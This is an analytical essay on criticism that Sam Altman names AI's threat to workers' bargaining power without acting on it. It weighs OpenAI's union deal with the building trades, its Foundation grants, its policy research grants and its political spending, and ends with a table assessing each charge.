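Hollywood's writers bargained across their industry in 2023. After a strike of nearly five months, their union won an agreement with the major studios that AI can't count as a writer and that a studio can't require a writer to use it. The studios could accept these terms because they all faced the same ones. But the writers were already organized across the industry, and only about 6 percent of American private-sector employees belong to a union. Low membership needn't prevent sectoral bargaining. In France, the government extends agreements to firms whose workers never joined a union. Congress would have to change American labor law to allow this,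 because the law is built around bargaining with single employers.

Worker representation on boards is a milder measure. In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 workers, and half in those with more than 2,000, where the shareholders' side still has the deciding vote. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, examined a 1994 reform that abolished the one-third rule for some newly founded companies. It found that worker representation had little or no effect on wages and, if anything, raised investment. This suggests that giving workers a minority of seats is unlikely to block new technology or to shift much income toward labor.

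OpenAI proposes giving employees a formal role in deciding how their employers use AI, starting with dangerous and repetitive tasks. A right to be consulted would give employers useful information but, unlike a right to refuse, would not change what employers could do if employees objected.

Workers can also gain leverage when they have less to lose by quitting. IPPR, a British think tank, proposes benefits that people keep when they change jobs, and a levy to fund training and representation. Suppose a worker would lose health insurance worth $10,000 by quitting. If the worker and employer split the gains from the job equally, making that insurance portable would raise the wage by $5,000, because the employer could no longer rely on the worker's fear of losing it.

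All of these measures depend on owners still needing workers. If AI could run a company without its staff, a strike would have little effect, so unions that want a say over AI have a reason to secure it in a written agreement while strikes can still hurt employers.

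## The criticism that Altman names the problem without acting

Altman did not use the summit to back a remedy, such as the public fund he had designed in 2021, and some critics thought this was typical of him. Wilkins, writing in Futurism the same week, agrees with Altman that AI weakens workers. But he complains that Altman keeps up his image as a "thoughtful steward of a dangerous technology" partly by "acknowledging painful truths he has no plan of acting on".

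### The argument in Futurism

Wilkins argues that by stating the obvious, Altman "frames the outcome as inevitable and washes his hands of responsibility". If nothing could have prevented a loss, nobody has to answer for it, including the company that sells the technology. Wilkins says the argument applies whether the remark was "tactical or sincere".

As evidence, he writes that OpenAI has made "zero commitment to worker welfare" and has, if anything, done the opposite. He gives three examples:

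1. OpenAI doesn't support sectoral bargaining, in the tech industry or anywhere else.
2. It doesn't campaign for lower living costs, which would help workers get through the change.
3. Workers have no representation in its governance.

He concludes that Altman's concern is "purely cosmetic".

These are reasonable things to look for. Sectoral bargaining and representation would give workers leverage, which Altman said AI threatens, and OpenAI could support all three without waiting to see how good AI gets. But few American companies do any of them, so their absence might only mean OpenAI behaves like other employers. Wilkins can fairly answer that other employers don't say their product may upset capitalism.

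Wilkins is less convincing about inevitability. Altman treated AI's progress as settled but society's response as open. His sentence about the GPU began with "if". Several minutes earlier, according to Rev's transcript, he had said that because AI would reshape the economy, neither companies nor a government should "impose a particular will" on how people use it. Wilkins mentions none of this. He has a better case on responsibility, because Altman did not say in his closing remarks what OpenAI itself would do for workers who lose out.

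### Other critics of the remarks

Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman admits AI has brought 'a real change'* makes the same case with the same three examples, and credits Futurism for its account of the speech. It adds that Altman seems to be "just throwing his hands up", and that this is concerning in someone who leads the industry. It offers no new evidence, so the two articles amount to one criticism.

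Futurism had responded similarly to Altman's February 2025 essay. In *AI Likely to Increase Inequality, Sam Altman Admits*, Tangermann quoted the line about the balance between capital and labor getting "messed up" and doubted that "vague ideas" such as a compute budget would help. He wrote that Altman often sounds as if he is selling dreams, and noted that the government Altman was backing had no interest in a level playing field. But he allowed that Altman might be giving a real warning.

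The two Futurism writers distrust Altman for nearly opposite reasons. Tangermann called AGI "a distant pipe dream", so Altman might have been worrying about something that would never happen. Wilkins thinks the damage to workers is so obvious that Altman deserves no credit for mentioning it. Tangermann's complaint about vagueness has held up better. Altman did have ideas in 2025, and OpenAI published more in April 2026, but mostly without amounts.

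### The deal with the building trades

The claim of "zero commitment to worker welfare" was false when Wilkins made it. On the day of the summit, OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million members. Ogunlesi asked Altman about the partnership halfway through the interview.

According to NABTU (2026), the partners want AI construction to support union careers and strengthen union apprenticeships. They also plan to work together on labor standards, safety, policy and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). OpenAI agreed to support TradesFutures, a nonprofit whose courses prepare people for apprenticeships. TradesFutures has more than 270 programs in 34 states.

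Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed $1.5 million over five years, or $300,000 a year. That is very small next to the more than $2.5 billion a year that the unions and their contractors already spend on training. OpenAI's yearly contribution would cover about one hour of that spending, and its whole commitment comes to 50 cents per union member.

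OpenAI also needs the people it is helping to train. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Axios that reaching 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 would take 20 percent more tradespeople than exist today. The deal therefore helps workers who already have bargaining power because employers are short of them. It does nothing for a claims clerk or a junior programmer, who are closer to the workers Altman had in mind when he talked about outworking a GPU.

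The follow-up helped workers more than the money did. In April, NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) set out the labor terms for a data center campus in Saline Township, Michigan, part of OpenAI's Stargate building program. Members of NABTU's 14 unions will build it under a national agreement between the unions and contractors. NABTU expects the project to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices.

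This resembles sectoral bargaining on a single building site, because contractors can't win work there by paying less than the agreed rate. The jobs will end when the construction does, but the agreement shows that OpenAI can influence the pay of people it doesn't employ.

### Training, living costs and the board

OpenAI had other programs for workers before the summit. Axios notes that it formed one union partnership, the National Academy for AI Instruction, with the American Federation of Teachers in the summer of 2025. That September, OpenAI (2025) announced certificates in AI skills and a platform for matching workers with employers. Such programs can help people keep up, but they also teach more people to use OpenAI's products. None of them strengthens a worker's position if the employer decides to use AI instead.

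OpenAI's nonprofit had given away much more than the company offered the building trades. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organizations in December 2025, for purposes that included economic opportunity, AI literacy and civic life.

Altman's aim of making intelligence too cheap to meter was the nearest thing he offered to a policy on living costs. It could lower the price of legal advice or tutoring, but it would do little about rent, on which most workers spend far more. Altman also acknowledged on stage that people blame data centers for higher electricity prices. He offered cheap intelligence as an answer to the problem of who gets access to AI, though Wilkins treats the line as proof of indifference to workers. Even so, access to AI doesn't replace a lost wage.

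Wilkins's point about governance was correct. The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and it includes Ogunlesi of BlackRock but no representative of workers. Labor came closest in 2025, when OpenAI set up a temporary advisory board that included the union leader Dolores Huerta. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) describes the advisory board's guidance as nonbinding. The advisory board recommended that OpenAI give the nonprofit much more money and consult communities widely about how AI affects them.

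A seat for OpenAI's own employees would not solve the problem Altman described, though. They are among the workers needed to build AI, and they already have leverage. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of them threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The people with the least say are those whose jobs OpenAI's customers might automate, and most of them work for other employers. They would need a representative from outside the company, such as a union official.

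### The Foundation's billion dollars

Thirteen days after the summit, the Foundation made a much larger promise. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Jobs and economic impact are only one of four areas the money is for, along with life sciences, community programs and "AI resilience", which covers children's safety, biological threats and the safety of AI models. The headline on Beaty's article, an Associated Press report that Fortune carried, suggests instead that the money is for people who lose their jobs to AI.

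Taylor gave no figure for jobs. Part of the billion isn't new money, because it counts toward the $25 billion that the Foundation promised in October 2025 for curing diseases and AI resilience. Even so, it would be a huge increase for a nonprofit that granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to Beaty. The Foundation can afford it, since OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025.

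In May, *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, committed an initial $250 million to measuring AI's effects on the economy, supporting workers through the disruption, and designing ways to share the gains. It set no deadline for spending the money and didn't specify whether it was part of the billion. OpenAI's framework puts 27 million American jobs at higher risk of automation. The $250 million, which is meant for a worldwide program, comes to about $9 for each of those jobs.

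The plan is more thoughtful than the sum suggests, and it addresses the worry that Altman raised and then dropped. Siddarth and Zaremba write that if labor's share of income falls, workers' bargaining power may fall too. They want to fund ways of giving workers "agency over AI deployment". They also consider insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, and tax rates that would rise automatically if labor's share fell. They concede that traditional retraining has "mixed evidence", a fair warning about OpenAI's own reliance on training.

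A commitment to spend does not yet help anyone. Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the Foundation has announced large grants in other areas. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the largest of those listed below. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) covers a second round of community grants, and the Rockefeller Foundation describes a joint program for cities.

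| Purpose | Amount | Connection with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific datasets for health research | More than $125 million | None |
| Community services, arts and local journalism (163 nonprofits) | $50 million | Indirect |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Includes economic mobility |
| Last grants from the first community fund | $9.5 million | Indirect |

These amounts have been announced, but recipients may not have the money yet. The list also leaves out programs such as the Foundation's work on Alzheimer's disease, so we can't tell from it whether the Foundation is on course to invest a billion dollars by March 2027. It does show that far more money has been announced for health than for jobs. The OpenAI Foundation's home page lists three priority programs, none named for jobs. That is only a hint about priorities, because Wojciech Zaremba runs one of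 them, AI resilience, and could manage the economic work from there.

### What happened to the research grants

When OpenAI published its policy paper in April, it offered to fund people who would develop the ideas. OpenAI followed through on 17 August, when *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 projects that will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The average cash grant is about $71,000. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027.

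About six of them deal directly with work and income:

- The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two think tanks that lean in different political directions, will plan for low, moderate and high disruption of jobs.
- The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that stay with a person across jobs. It will also draft a "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes.
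- The Tax Foundation, where DiSalvo and York work, will study how to raise revenue if income moves from wages to profits.
- The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare ways of spreading ownership, including employee ownership.
- The Centre for European Policy Studies will examine who receives the gains from AI in Europe.
- The Windfall Trust will run working groups on taxes, jobs and welfare in several countries.

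The other projects range from hospital records in São Paulo to biological threats. The recipients come from both left and right, and a grant of this size is unlikely to make the Tax Foundation recommend whatever OpenAI would like on capital taxes. But no union is among the recipients, and none of the projects is about sectoral bargaining. Employee ownership is the closest any of them comes to addressing workers' power over a company.

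OpenAI has also continued to pay for training. In November it gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach AI skills to as many as 25,000 young people, with priority for those out of work and education. OpenAI says the program will run for 18 months. The grant amounts to £40 per person if the program reaches all 25,000.

### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

The harshest criticism of the April paper came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a post on X in which he argued that the paper's proposals would change society fundamentally and be very hard to pass, so they won't simply "emerge as an organic alternative". If OpenAI isn't going to fight for them, he wrote, the paper is "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

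Leicht seems to mean that a company can praise grand reforms that won't pass as a way to avoid modest rules that have a chance. For example, a legislator who proposes a safety audit might be told that the real task is a new social contract, and end up with neither. Leicht said it would be better for the AI industry to put its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda.

Other policy experts were kinder. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, told Goldman that OpenAI deserved credit for putting the ideas on paper, but that she had already heard all of them at nine forums on AI policy while working in the Senate. She sees the problem as the gap between naming solutions and building ways to achieve them. Her complaint is close to Wilkins's, and she has watched Congress fail to act on the same ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought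 the paper was useful because governments are behind, but warned that the debate shouldn't "end with the same company that started it".

Political spending gives some support to Leicht's suspicion. Goldman reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that favors policies friendly to the AI industry. She also names Lehane as a reputed force behind the committee. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and his team wrote the April paper.

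Brockman's donations are personal, and Goldman reports none by OpenAI itself, so the company isn't answerable for them as it is for its own lobbying. But when its president funds a committee and its chief of global affairs has influence there, politicians are likely to assume that the committee speaks for OpenAI.

The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who wrote the state's AI safety and transparency law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Goldman that Bores had pushed "the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Calvin liked the April paper's ideas on auditing and incident reporting, and hoped the paper meant such attacks would stop. He has also accused OpenAI itself of using intimidation to weaken a California AI safety bill, and of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext for targeting critics. Encode was one of those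 critics, so Calvin is not a neutral source.

These disputes are all about safety and transparency. They don't show that OpenAI or its executives have opposed unions, higher taxes on capital or benefits for displaced workers. They do show that the company's leaders know how to fight for a policy they care about, which makes the lack of a similar fight for workers more noticeable. The main exception is public ownership, since Altman had been suggesting a government stake in OpenAI to the White House long before the paper came out. That counts against the idea that he never meant any of it.

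### How much one company can do

Altman's best defense, which he gave at the summit, is that decisions about a technology that changes society this much "do not belong to the handful of companies" developing it. On this view, it would be worse if OpenAI had a plan for labor and capital and imposed it. He wanted companies to have "a real voice" as experts while society agreed on the rules, preferably faster than it does now.

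OpenAI also has limited power to act alone. If it refused to sell its models to employers who wanted to replace staff, those employers could buy from Anthropic or Google, or download a Chinese model. OpenAI can't legislate for sectoral bargaining, and by the earlier figures, giving the public 5 percent of the company would pay each adult about $8 a year. Only governments can redistribute income on the scale that Altman's warning implies.

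Altman's candor also has some value. A company that sells a replacement for labor has good reason to talk only about productivity, but Altman told an audience of investors, union presidents and cabinet members that his product might weaken workers. A politician who wants to act can now quote him. Wilkins gives him no credit because the point is obvious, but it is still harder to dismiss when it comes from someone who would profit by denying it.

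These replies explain why OpenAI can't fix the problem alone. They don't explain why it leaves undone the things it could do without anyone's permission:

- **Pay.** The Michigan agreement shows that OpenAI can have a say in labor terms at its contractors. It could ask for similar terms in its other supply contracts.
- **Governance.** The Foundation's board can choose a new member when it likes. In September it added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It could add a union leader in the same way, and a board seat would cost almost nothing and give no advantage to a rival.
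- **Hours.** OpenAI recommends that other employers try a 32-hour week, and it could run a trial of its own.
- **Lobbying.** Its global affairs team could ask Congress to allow bargaining across whole industries, or press for any of the tax changes in the April paper.

Lobbying matters most because it also answers Altman's point about democracy. A company can leave a decision to voters and still speak up, and Altman himself asked for a voice. A company that speaks up about safety rules and data center permits, but rarely about workers' bargaining rights, is already influencing which issues the democratic process addresses first.

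### Which charges hold

| Charge | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman presents the loss of workers' power as inevitable | Weak. He stated it as a condition and left the rules to voters | Weaker, since he has argued for public ownership |
| He has no plan to act | True of what he said on stage, though colleagues were already drafting proposals | False about plans. Largely true about results, since the main reforms still need governments |
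| OpenAI has made no commitment to worker welfare | False, but the commitments were small and mostly for training | False. The sums are larger, but most of the grants announced are for other causes |
| It doesn't support sectoral bargaining | True | Still true as a policy, with a partial exception for construction |
| It doesn't campaign for lower living costs | Largely true, unless cheaper AI counts | Largely true. One research grant concerns the supply of energy |
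| Workers have no representation in its governance | True | True on the public record |
| The April paper is cover for avoiding regulation | Not yet made | Unproven. OpenAI paid for research and discussed a public stake, but has not visibly campaigned for most of the agenda |

Whether Altman's concern is "purely cosmetic" depends on his motives, and his actions are mixed evidence of them. He raised the subject in 2025 without anyone pressing him, and he offered the government part of his own company, which he didn't need to do just to appear concerned. But most of what OpenAI and its Foundation have announced for workers is training, research and services. The building trades are the only group whose bargaining position OpenAI has clearly helped to strengthen, and it needs them to build its data centers.
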